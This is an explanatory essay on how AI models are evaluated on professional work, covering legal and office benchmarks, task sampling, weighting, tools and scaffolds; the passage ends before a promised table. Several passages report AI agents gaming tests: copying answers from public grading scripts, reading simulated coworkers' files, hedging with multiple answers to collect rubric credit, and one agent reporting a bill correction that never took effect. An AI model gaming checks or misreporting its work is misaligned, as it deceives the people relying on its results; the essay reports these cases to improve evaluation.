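# Evaluating AI models on real professional tasks

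## Static benchmarks and professional-task evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. For most of the short history of large language models, the text-producing systems behind AI assistants, the usual test was a static benchmark, a set of fixed questions and answers that testers reuse for each new model. In a professional-task evaluation, the model does the work of a profession, such as writing a memo for a deal team or a care plan for a patient, and graders judge the result by that profession's standard.

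Many of the best-known static benchmarks are based on school and professional exams. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) collects exam-style questions across dozens of subjects, and MedQA draws on medical licensing exams. LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, instead combines existing legal datasets with short tasks that legal professionals wrote. All three are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers developed professional-task evaluations in response to their weaknesses.

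### How a static benchmark works

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks, one of which concerns change of control. Many commercial contracts contain a clause that takes effect when control of one party changes, for instance because it merges with another company or sells all or nearly all of its assets. The clause may give the other party a right to terminate, or require the party changing hands to ask for consent or give notice. The model reads a single clause and answers yes or no to whether it does any of these things. In one example, a party that sells substantially all its assets need not seek consent but must send written notice. The correct answer is yes because a notice requirement is enough, but a careless reader who stops at the words about consent would answer no.

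A program compares the model's answer with the stored label, and the score reflects how often they match. The questions came from CUAD, a collection of 500 contracts in which annotators had labeled clauses of up to 41 types. For each type they used, Guha and colleagues mixed clauses of that type with an equal number picked at random from other types, so a model that guesses scores about 50%.

A test is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. LegalBench is close to this point, with the fifteen best models scoring between 83.4% and 87.4% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The more questions a test has, the smaller the differences it can detect. For a model that gets 87% right on 1,000 independent questions, the 95% margin is about two points either way, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Some tests take longer to saturate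 than others. In a podcast by the research group Epoch AI, its benchmarking lead Greg Burnham argues that GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years, and he credits the expense of having experts test one another's questions.

Contamination occurs when test tasks or answers are in a model's training data or available to it during the test. This can happen without cheating. For example, the CUAD contracts come from EDGAR, the public database of US company filings, so training data that includes large amounts of web text may well contain them.

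The deeper worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a tape measure gives a person's height directly, but testers have to infer an ability such as "mathematical reasoning" from scores. If the tests are valid, scores on several tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

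The change-of-control question probably measures whether a model recognises such a clause when given one, but it is much less clear whether it measures the ability to review a contract. Some CUAD contracts run past a hundred pages, and that length was a main difficulty in the original dataset. LegalBench removes that difficulty and also makes half the clauses positive, a proportion no real contract has.

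### From exam question to live use

Evaluators have moved away from exam questions in several ways, and change-of-control provisions appear in enough of the resulting evaluations to illustrate what each approach adds.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a language model for Japanese law, includes a test with open questions. The model reads a scenario and one contract clause that the other side has proposed, then lists the risks for its client, suggests points to negotiate and rewrites the clause. Free-text answers can't be matched word for word to an answer key, so the testers mark them with a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted. Their rubric has three to six points per clause, taken from the official commentary on a set of model contracts. The commentary focuses on how a clause will affect a start-up later, for instance in a merger or a stock-market listing.

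The automated judge is an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, that grades other models' answers. When it answered the questions itself, it covered 47.8% of the points. I would not take this to mean that it is half as good as a lawyer.

An answer can receive no credit for sound points that the commentary leaves out, and a model that grades its own answers doesn't provide an independent check. Still, the open format requires the model to select which points to include, unlike a yes/no question. But a lawyer has to write the criteria, and people can dispute the grades.

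A deliverable is the finished product of a task, such as a memo, spreadsheet, care plan or lesson plan. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a change-of-control task from LAB, the benchmark created by Harvey, their company, which builds AI agents for lawyers (an agent is a model that works in many steps with tools). In the task, a fictional software company is about to be sold for $458 million. The agent gets a short note from a partner and a folder with eight important contracts, plus papers that may not matter, such as a deferred compensation plan. It has to review each contract, rate each risk and recommend what to do. The instructions, input files, allowed tools and means of grading together form the task package.

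The rubric for this memo has 57 criteria covering nine planted issues. One criterion checks whether the memo states that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Another checks whether it reconciles the agreements' different definitions of "change of control", a problem that a reader can find only by comparing the contracts. Harvey counts a task as complete only if the memo meets every criterion, arguing that a risk missed before closing can surface afterwards.

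Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports an independent run on 120 private tasks. The best model in July 2026 met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks. Much of the gap arises because a task counts as complete only if every criterion is met. If a memo had a 93.6% chance on each of 57 independent criteria, it would meet all of them about 2% of the time (0.936⁵⁷ ≈ 0.023). The run cost about $18.90 and took about 17 minutes per task, far more than a yes/no question would.

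Other evaluators compare the model's work with a reference deliverable, a professional's finished work on the same task. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, whose win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

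*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) places tasks in a simulated office, among the emails and files that surround real work. To build it, bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out invented projects for five to ten days, sending emails and drafting documents. This produced 33 "worlds", 12 of them legal, with an average of 166 files each and working mail, chat and calendar applications. The tasks include contract review, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026). A change-of-control request might be only two lines long, leaving the agent to work out from old emails which draft is current.

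In these evaluations, the score depends partly on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, open files and work in many steps. A poor scaffold, too little time or too small a budget can cause under-elicitation, where the model scores lower than it could. Vidgen and colleagues stopped any run that reached 250 steps and counted it as a failure, though they found that agents still going by then were typically stuck in a loop.

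They also had experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks complete 96 of them. This is one way to get a human baseline, the measured performance of professionals on the same tasks under stated conditions. The experts took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimated 1.70, and the exercise revealed minor faults in a tenth of the tasks. When the benchmark launched in January 2026, the best agent passed 24.0% of all tasks.

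The simulated office differs from the memo task in more than difficulty, since it has richer surroundings but usually requires a smaller product. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a message, and the average rubric has about four criteria.

No one in these tests pushes back on the agent's work, either. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) come closer in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, with tasks in which the agent responds to a counterparty's edits and decides what to accept, negotiate, reject or escalate to a human. But they test each stage of the negotiation separately, and acknowledge that this does not show whether an agent could conduct a whole negotiation.

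To measure a tool in live use, a firm would give it to some of the lawyers who review contracts for change of control and record the hours they spend, the clauses they miss and how much the partner rewrites. The closest evidence comes from controlled trials, which test people using AI on set legal tasks but don't involve a live client. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested a newer reasoning model and a specialised legal tool, and found that quality rose significantly too.

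People also respond to how a tool presents its output. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Testing a model on its own could not have shown this difference. However, such experiments are slow because researchers have to recruit and train people, and the model they studied may be out of date by the time they publish.

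### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of construct validity in this field. It started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445.

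The reviewers used a common questionnaire to record what ability each article was intended to measure, whether that ability was defined, where the tasks came from, how they were scored, and what claims were based on the scores. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number.

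Most authors (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Scoring used exact matching in 81.3% of benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 32.4% compared results with a human baseline, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors claimed.

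These percentages are less precise than they look. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, before the professional-task evaluations described above. It is therefore good evidence that the older tests often had weak foundations, but it can't show whether the newer ones are better founded.

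Some of its eight recommendations are harder to follow with realistic work. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to measure only the intended ability. But in the Artificial Analysis version of LAB, a deliverable must have the exact filename given in the instructions, so a sound memo can fail because of its filename, which has little to do with law.

### The case for static tests

Static tests cost little to run, so they can cover many models and tasks. Guha and colleagues tested 20 models in their first study and reported separately on six kinds of legal reasoning. A law firm that wants to rule out weak models before paying for a longer trial could reasonably start with a static test. Questions with fixed answers can also reflect real work. Guha and colleagues count clause classification among their most practically useful tasks because lawyers spend so much time on it.

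Static benchmarks are also repeatable. A LegalBench question from 2023 and its answer are the same today. By contrast, Artificial Analysis has already moved its version of LAB to v1.1, whose scores are not directly comparable with those at launch. Builders can make scores easier to compare by keeping some tasks, called anchor tasks, in both the old and new versions of a test. An agent's results can also vary between attempts at the same task. In APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, 40.0% at least once in eight attempts, and 11.0% on all eight.

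Static tests are easy to check because their questions and answers are fixed. Anyone who doubts an answer key can read the question and dispute the answer, without having to work out how an automated judge graded a forty-page memo. Researchers have found mistakes in the keys. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, but its chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which suggests that these are shares of the fifty most suspect questions rather than of each whole test.

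Narrow questions can also show why a model fails a realistic task. Pereyra and Grupen (2026), in *LAB*, built a synthetic law firm with 9,288 files and found that two strong models met only about half of the grading criteria. The models mostly reasoned correctly about the documents they found, but often stopped before finding everything. Establishing this required reading the agents' step-by-step records. Giving a model the relevant clause and asking what it means tests reading separately from searching from the start, and costs very little.

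## Choosing tasks that represent the work

Realistic tasks are so expensive to write, run and grade that an evaluation can include only a small part of what a profession does. Passing 60% of the tasks in a legal test means a model can do 60% of legal work only if the tasks resemble lawyers' work in kind, difficulty and proportion. Readers tend to overlook this condition and take the score as a fact about the whole profession. A representative sample of tasks is harder to draw than one of voters, because pollsters can pick names from a register and nobody has a register of everything lawyers do.

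Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, warn that a benchmark named after a whole profession may sample only a small fraction of its work. Tasks that look alike can also belong to different activities. Compiling a table of figures from several reports might be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and each has different standards. Hua and colleagues therefore want benchmark builders to state which activity each task represents, and they list 18, including analysis, inspection, record-keeping and advising.

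Existing tests, as a group, are far from a proportional sample of real work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with US employment data, using a language model to match tasks to occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%, though they estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute the imbalance to builders favouring work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

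### Official occupation lists

Many builders start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with nearly 18,800 short descriptions of tasks in some 900 occupations. Working systematically through a list they did not write makes it harder for builders to pick only the tasks that suit a model. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) did this in *Self-Building Benchmarks* for 123 occupations in business, computing and management. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what tools and materials each of 2,058 core tasks required. Only 149 tasks, or 7%, suited a text-only test without tools. Even a systematic start can therefore produce an unrepresentative sample, because most of the listed tasks are impractical to test.

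Sampling skills instead of occupations can cover more employment with fewer tasks. The 2025 study *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* groups tasks by the skills that occupations share, then designs a few versatile tasks for each skill. This saves a lot of money, but two jobs that share a skill, such as preparing a table of figures, may have different standards for it.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a much larger part of the O\*NET list. GPT-4 first picked out the 11,768 of 18,786 tasks that a language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios of about 150 words for each task. It checked that each scenario covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a text answer and contained all the necessary information. This step removed another 232 tasks.

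An O\*NET entry is usually a single line, so GPT-5 had to invent nearly all the other details. One entry for restaurant work reads "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." In GPT-5's version, the till system has just failed, and the worker must write three checks for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts, a gift card and separate tax rates for food and alcohol.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then judged whether the scenario was realistic and representative. If they approved it, they rated answers from five of the study's 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

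The March 2026 version of the study covered over 3,000 tasks and 17,205 ratings, and 60% of the answers were rated 7 or higher. The best models' success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Longer tasks were only a little harder, with the predicted success rate falling by about 7.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a person needed. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across many kinds of work, like a rising tide, rather than like a "crashing wave", in which models would go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to passing nearly all of them.

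These results held up as the sample grew. In July 2026, with 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, Mertens and colleagues again found that 60% of answers were acceptable without edits. About half (49.7%) were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

The sample is another reason for caution. In March it contained too much white-collar work, and Mertens and colleagues thought that occupations that are harder to survey might also be harder to automate. The highest success rate, 72.5%, was for installation, maintenance and repair, but it comes from only 120 ratings, or 24 scenarios at five ratings each. It also covers only tasks a repairer could do in writing, which excludes the repairs themselves.

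### Tasks that experts devise

GDPval uses official statistics to choose occupations, and then has professionals write the tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe four steps:

1. **Sectors.** They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP.
2. **Occupations.** In each sector they chose up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all.
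3. **Tasks.** Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 30 per occupation, or 1,320.
4. **Review.** Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer checked it against the project's rules. Another, from the same occupation, checked that it was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the materials provided. A third worked with the writer on revisions until the task met the required standard.

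To decide whether an occupation was mainly digital, the researchers had GPT-4o label each of its O\*NET tasks as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by their O\*NET ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight.

Experts know which details matter and can supply realistic files, and GDPval's reviewers rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness. But experts also choose which parts of their job to submit, and may prefer those that are easy to turn into tasks. GDPval had them match their tasks to O\*NET entries to broaden the coverage, but the 220 public tasks cover only 14% of the relevant O\*NET tasks (208 of 1,470). They cover a much larger share of O\*NET's broad "work activities", 63% (26 of 41).

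In one of the public tasks, a compliance specialist has to create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. Hua and colleagues classify this as design. The task ends before anyone uses the tool to review an application, which is when the inspection and record-keeping would happen. Success is evidence that a model can draft such a tool, but little evidence that it can review grant applications.

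GDPval's results for single occupations are also imprecise. If a model succeeds on half of 30 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, and with the five public tasks per occupation it is over 40. GDPval is therefore much better for comparing models overall than for ranking them on, say, accountants' tasks. Still, Wang and colleagues found that it had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks they studied. In a version of the GDPval paper on the review site OpenReview, Patwardhan and colleagues also make a more modest claim, describing the contents as "digital knowledge-work tasks".

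### Past paid projects

The Remote Labor Index draws its tasks from real work, using projects that clients paid freelancers to complete on the hiring platform Upwork. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes these projects as more realistic than tasks devised for a test. However, they cover a narrower range of work, because evaluators have to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Most are multimedia projects, such as animation and product design. Clients also tend to send freelancers work that needs little knowledge of the company, so these projects are a poor guide to what a company's employees do.

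### Work that people want to delegate

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks mainly by economic value because they think this encourages developers to replace workers. They start instead from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over. Li and colleagues selected 35 occupations with an average above 3, ranked by total wages. Within these, they kept duties that also scored above 3 and could be turned into digital tasks with gradable results. Experts sketched the tasks and used AI to help expand them into instructions, files and rubrics. JobBench has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set.

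The duty that news reporters most wanted to delegate was checking facts against reference materials. Li and colleagues cite a GDPval task that provides a packet of sources and requires an edited article. Their own task provides several years of water-quality data and federal guidance, and the agent has to work out where pollution exceeded the limits and which communities are at risk. This does seem closer to what reporters wanted, but the comparison covers only one task from each set, and GDPval has 30 per occupation.

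The tasks people want to delegate are also an unrepresentative sample of their work. A reporter might gladly hand over fact-checking but want to keep doing interviews. JobBench is a sensible way to test whether AI could do the work reporters don't want, but it can't measure how much of a reporter's job AI could do. Li and colleagues advise against using it to decide whether AI can replace workers.

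### Fields where AI may matter most

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, concentrates on the fields where frontier models should have the most impact, instead of trying to represent the whole economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to select fields by share of GDP or from O\*NET, arguing that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks already can't justify the price of the best models. GDPx has 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research itself. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

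This is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, although the name is misleading because the test deliberately doesn't use GDP as a guide. The choice of fields depends on SemiAnalysis's forecast of where AI will matter, which others can't yet check.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Some models' safety filters block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems act as intended), which lowers their scores. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think one could argue that either ranking is the correct one.

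### How weights change the result

Leaving out a field gives it a weight of zero. More generally, an overall score is a weighted average of the scores on each kind of work:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score on one kind of work and each w is that work's share of the total, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose model A scores 70% on documents and 30% on spreadsheets, while model B scores 50% and 60%.

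| Documents : spreadsheets | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 : 20 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = **62** | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = **52** |
| 30 : 70 | 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = **42** | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 60 = **57** |

Model A leads by 10 points in an office that mostly writes documents, and model B leads by 15 in one that mostly builds spreadsheets. They tie at 54 when documents make up 60% of the work. Because the better model depends on the mix of work, a buyer who sees only one overall score could easily choose the wrong one. Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar split when GDPval launched, with GPT-5 doing better on plain text and Claude Opus 4.1 on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides.

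A plain average over tasks implicitly weights each occupation by its number of tasks. GDPval uses GDP and wages to select occupations but includes the same number of tasks for each, so averaging over all the tasks counts every occupation equally, however many people work in it. Weighting by employment, wages or hours would also be defensible, and each could produce a different ranking. If the evaluator publishes a score for each occupation, and each score is based on enough tasks, a firm would do best to weight those scores by how its own staff spend their time.

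### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

Benchmark builders have good reason to want hard tasks, since models soon saturate a test made of easy ones. Kan and colleagues call difficulty the most notable feature of GDPx, where the top score was 12% at launch and 19.3% later the same month. But if builders make a test hard by discarding the tasks current models can do, the score no longer shows how well models do the profession's work.

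If model X passes 700 of a fair sample of 1,000 tasks and the builders keep only the 300 it fails, X now scores 0%. Model Y also passes 700 of the original tasks but fails only 150 of the remaining 300, so it scores 50%. The two models are equally good at the job as a whole, and the gap comes entirely from using X as the filter.

The same filter also raises the share of faulty tasks. If 50 of the original 1,000 tasks have a wrong answer key or a missing file, so that no model can pass them, their share rises from 5% of the original sample to 17% of the filtered one.

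Milder versions of this selection are common. Patwardhan and colleagues had a model flag GDPval tasks that seemed too simple, such as those that would take five minutes, though plenty of real office work is that quick. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative.

For JobBench, Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if, between them, the agents satisfied more than 90% of its rubric. This is a good way to catch impossible or badly written tasks, but it also removes real work that no model can do yet. The best agent's 45.9% on the main set is therefore a share of work that agents had already shown to be largely achievable.

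JobBench also gives an idea of how much task difficulty affects scores. Models score 26 to 31 points higher on its easy set, which covers the same occupations as the main set but has fewer conflicting sources and requires no web search. An evaluator who has to favour hard tasks can limit the resulting bias by reporting scores on them separately from scores on an unfiltered sample.

### Work that the tests leave out

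Some work doesn't fit a benchmark's format, so it is missing however carefully builders choose tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval excludes physical tasks and tasks that involve extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people.

Confidential work is hard to replace with an imitation. People building an evaluation can invent a client or remove the names from a real file, but Brand and Burnham note that cleaning the data this way may also simplify it.

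Conversation is perhaps the part of office work that benchmarks miss most. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks barely cover interacting with others, although most jobs require it. When test writers do include such work, they often turn it into a writing task. In one scenario from Mertens and colleagues, a student with dyslexia needs help during office hours with an essay due the next day, and the model has to outline how it would run a 30-minute video call. A good outline is useful, but the tutor's job is to notice during the call when the student hasn't understood and try something else.

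Because of these gaps, even a high score can cover less than half of an occupation's work. An occupation only just passes GDPval's digital test if 60% of its weighted tasks are done on a computer. A model that could do 80% of those tasks would cover 48% of the occupation's work (0.8 × 0.6). It would fail another 12%, and the remaining 40% would be untested.

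## Files, tools, time and instructions given to the model

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks depending on what evaluators give it to work with. *Is Bash All You Need?* includes an example from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 24.1% of the tasks when it had to use a menu of ready-made tools, and 50.6% when it could type commands directly into the computer. The tasks and the basic instructions were the same both times.

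### Finding the right files

Each task in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index comes with only the files it needs. In one GDPval task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment. The package contains the request and a price list, so the price list is clearly relevant.

In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the relevant files. Brand and Burnham describe a task in which it calculates the value of payments to shareholders if a company becomes a real-estate investment trust. The file system holds documents about that company, a spreadsheet for the calculation, and files from unrelated companies and projects. APEX-Agents also deliberately includes duplicates and half-finished work. Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic this disorder is, and they think the cleaner packages suit freelance projects.

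*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) let messy files build up over time by having AI models play the staff of 23 organisations. One organisation began with 27 files and produced 470 more in 181 simulated days. The 406 benchmark tasks come with an average of 45 files each, and include only files that the employee responsible for the task could have seen at the time.

APEX-Agents turns web search off so that every run uses the same material. This considerably changes legal research, which Vidgen and colleagues count as the most common type of legal task (47 of 160). The agent searches a file system that is certain to contain everything it needs, while a lawyer searching a legal database has no such guarantee.

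GDPval and the Remote Labor Index allow web access, which is more natural but harder to control. Sources can disappear, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a time that is now in the past. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

### Invented clients and missing details

Of the 33 worlds in APEX-Agents, 22 contain only fictional companies and people, and nine put real companies in fictional scenarios.

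Removing details from real files can simplify a task, because those details often carry information. Dates in a patient's record show which symptom came first, and a client's old emails show which terms the client has already refused. Removing details can also make a task impossible, such as when a legal deadline depends on a deleted date. Invented data avoids such gaps, but it has only the complications its authors thought of.

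*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) fills 23 real business applications with public and AI-generated data. One task involves a client company called Arcturus Digital, whose contact is Elena Vasquez. Claude Opus 4.6 entered both names in the accounting software, which created a customer record for the person instead of the company. The model then attached the invoices and a payment to the wrong record. A later report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance, so the model concluded that the work was correct. It earned 8 of 33 points and lost 10 because of this mistake.

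If the builders had replaced both names with "the client", the trap would probably have disappeared. Consistent invented names therefore preserve more of the difficulty than blanks do.

### Tools

Vidgen and colleagues count 63 tools in a standard APEX-Agents world, while Brand and Burnham count 79. The tools cover nine applications, including mail, spreadsheets and code execution. At launch, the agent started with no tools and had to look up and add each one it needed. Agents added tools about 200,000 times in the launch runs, making this the second most common action after running code.

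Brand and Burnham suspected that this arrangement held models back (under-elicitation). Many of the tools only wrap Python software that models already know how to use, so a coding scaffold might work better.

*Is Bash All You Need?* tested almost exactly this by giving models a shell, which let them run programs by typing commands. On APEX-Agents, the shell raised the share of tasks completed from 24.2% to 30.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 23.3% to 28.3% for GPT-5.5, at a lower cost per task. Poor tools do explain some of the failures, but only a small part. Most of the remaining failures involved missed requirements, misapplied professional rules or wrong numbers. The choice of tools affected legal tasks least.

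More freedom also gives an agent more ways to cheat. While developing their tests, the researchers saw some agents with shell access copying answers from TheAgentCompany's public grading scripts. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked both methods before the runs they reported.

SaaS-Bench is much more restrictive because its agents can work only through a web browser, by clicking, typing and reading pages. Of its 106 tasks, 99 involve at least two applications. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available partial credit but fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. These results are good evidence about whether agents in spring 2026 could use software built for people, but weaker evidence about whether they could do the underlying administrative work, since a company could connect an agent directly to its databases.

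Changing the whole scaffold can affect scores even more than changing the tools. Wei and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 406 tasks in three scaffolds, and its average partial-credit score was 61.9 in their own scaffold, 48.6 in Pi and 40.7 in OpenCode. Their scaffold may have had an advantage because they also built the tasks. On MBABench 2.0, a test of financial modelling in spreadsheets, the data company Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra as passing 16 of 101 tasks (15.8%) in the coding tool Codex and 8 (7.9%) in ChatGPT.

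### One instruction and no questions

In most of these tests, the model gets one written instruction, works alone and hands in a result. The APEX-Agents system prompt (the standing instructions every agent receives) tells agents they must attempt the task and can't ask for help or clarification.

If models could ask questions, each would get different information, which would make their scores harder to compare. People would also have to answer the questions. The APEX-Agents launch involved 30,720 runs (8 agents × 480 tasks × 8 attempts), so answering one question per run, at five minutes each, would take 2,560 hours.

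In a survey by Vidgen and colleagues, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers said communications and meetings took up 28% of their working time. A test with a single instruction can't show whether a model asks about an ambiguous request, responds well to criticism or tells a client that their plan is a bad idea.

Barring models from asking questions also affects their answers. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had begun to give several answers to tasks that called for one. A banker who isn't sure whether to use the mean or the median in a valuation can ask or choose one, but an agent could present both and get credit, because the rubric checked only whether the response included the right answer.

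In version 1.1, released in September 2026, multiple answers like this score zero. The builders also added clarifying facts to emails, spreadsheets and other files, and told agents to look there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. Both did much better when they searched. This is a clever substitute for a conversation because every model gets the same emails. However, it tests whether an agent looks for an answer that is already in the files, and in an office the client may not have written the answer down.

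### Simulated clients and colleagues

Some evaluators use another AI model to play the user. ThinkingBox-Bench, which *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses to test agents, has 516 support tasks in areas such as car insurance and hotel bookings. The agent has to ask for information that only the simulated user has. In τ³-Banking's 97 tasks, the agent has to solve a bank customer's problem by following procedures spread over hundreds of documents. When Mercor, which makes APEX-Agents, runs τ³-Banking, GPT-5.2 plays the customer, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*.

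Simulated people are cheap and always available, but they can introduce faults. TheAgentCompany has 17 simulated coworkers, whom agents contact through a chat application. In the original release, these coworkers sometimes missed messages, ended conversations too early or carried over memories from previous tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* had to fix all three problems. Without the fixes, an agent could fail because a colleague never replied.

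A simulated client may also be easier to deal with than a real one. A model playing a customer has a correct description of the problem and usually answers direct questions, whereas real customers may misdescribe the problem or change their minds.

OfficeTown shows how hard it is to keep conversation in a benchmark. In the full simulation, assistants can ask their managers to clarify a request, and managers review the work and send it back for changes. But Wei and colleagues edited the assignments into self-contained requests for the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's 74.4% on these tasks is therefore a score for completing office assignments alone.

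### The Remote Labor Index's change of set-up

The Remote Labor Index is a good example of under-elicitation because its evaluators have greatly improved the models' working conditions. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it with projects that had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours. Brand and Burnham report that the first models tested had one hour per project and little relevant software already installed.

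An AI model can write much faster than a person, but rendering an animation still takes time. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 weren't available because the evaluators used Linux, which doesn't support them. One scaffold steered models towards a separate video generator, so a model could fail a project because the generator couldn't render text well.

By July 2026 the conditions were much better. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when needed. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool for operating a desktop. These conditions probably still limit models on some projects, since the agents continue to use free programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

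The evaluators also added a critic, a second agent that opens each deliverable, compares it with the client's brief and sends it back for changes until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. They found that agents rated their own work too highly. The same problem appears in SaaS-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March and tried to correct it, but never checked that the change had worked. Its final report gave the date as 20 March, but the bill still had the wrong date, which was enough to fail the task. A critic might have caught the error.

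The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token (the small unit of text that developers charge for). The Center for AI Safety chose these amounts so that few projects would reach the limit. That suits a test of what each model can do, but a client who wants the best work for a fixed price would need a comparison at equal cost, which the Center plans to study. Even the larger budget was only about a quarter of the average fee clients had paid per project, which was about $600.

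### Separating a better model from better conditions

The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% in July 2026, but both the models and their working conditions had changed. To find out how much each contributed, evaluators would have to run an old model under the new conditions, a new model under the old conditions, or preferably both. The Center for AI Safety's announcement gives results under the July conditions for only the three new models.

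Some evidence suggests that the models themselves improved a lot. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the evaluators had extended the time limit and installed more software. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 under similar conditions, though Fable 5 had a larger budget.

*Is Bash All You Need?* makes it possible to do the full calculation for TheAgentCompany. These are the average partial-credit scores:

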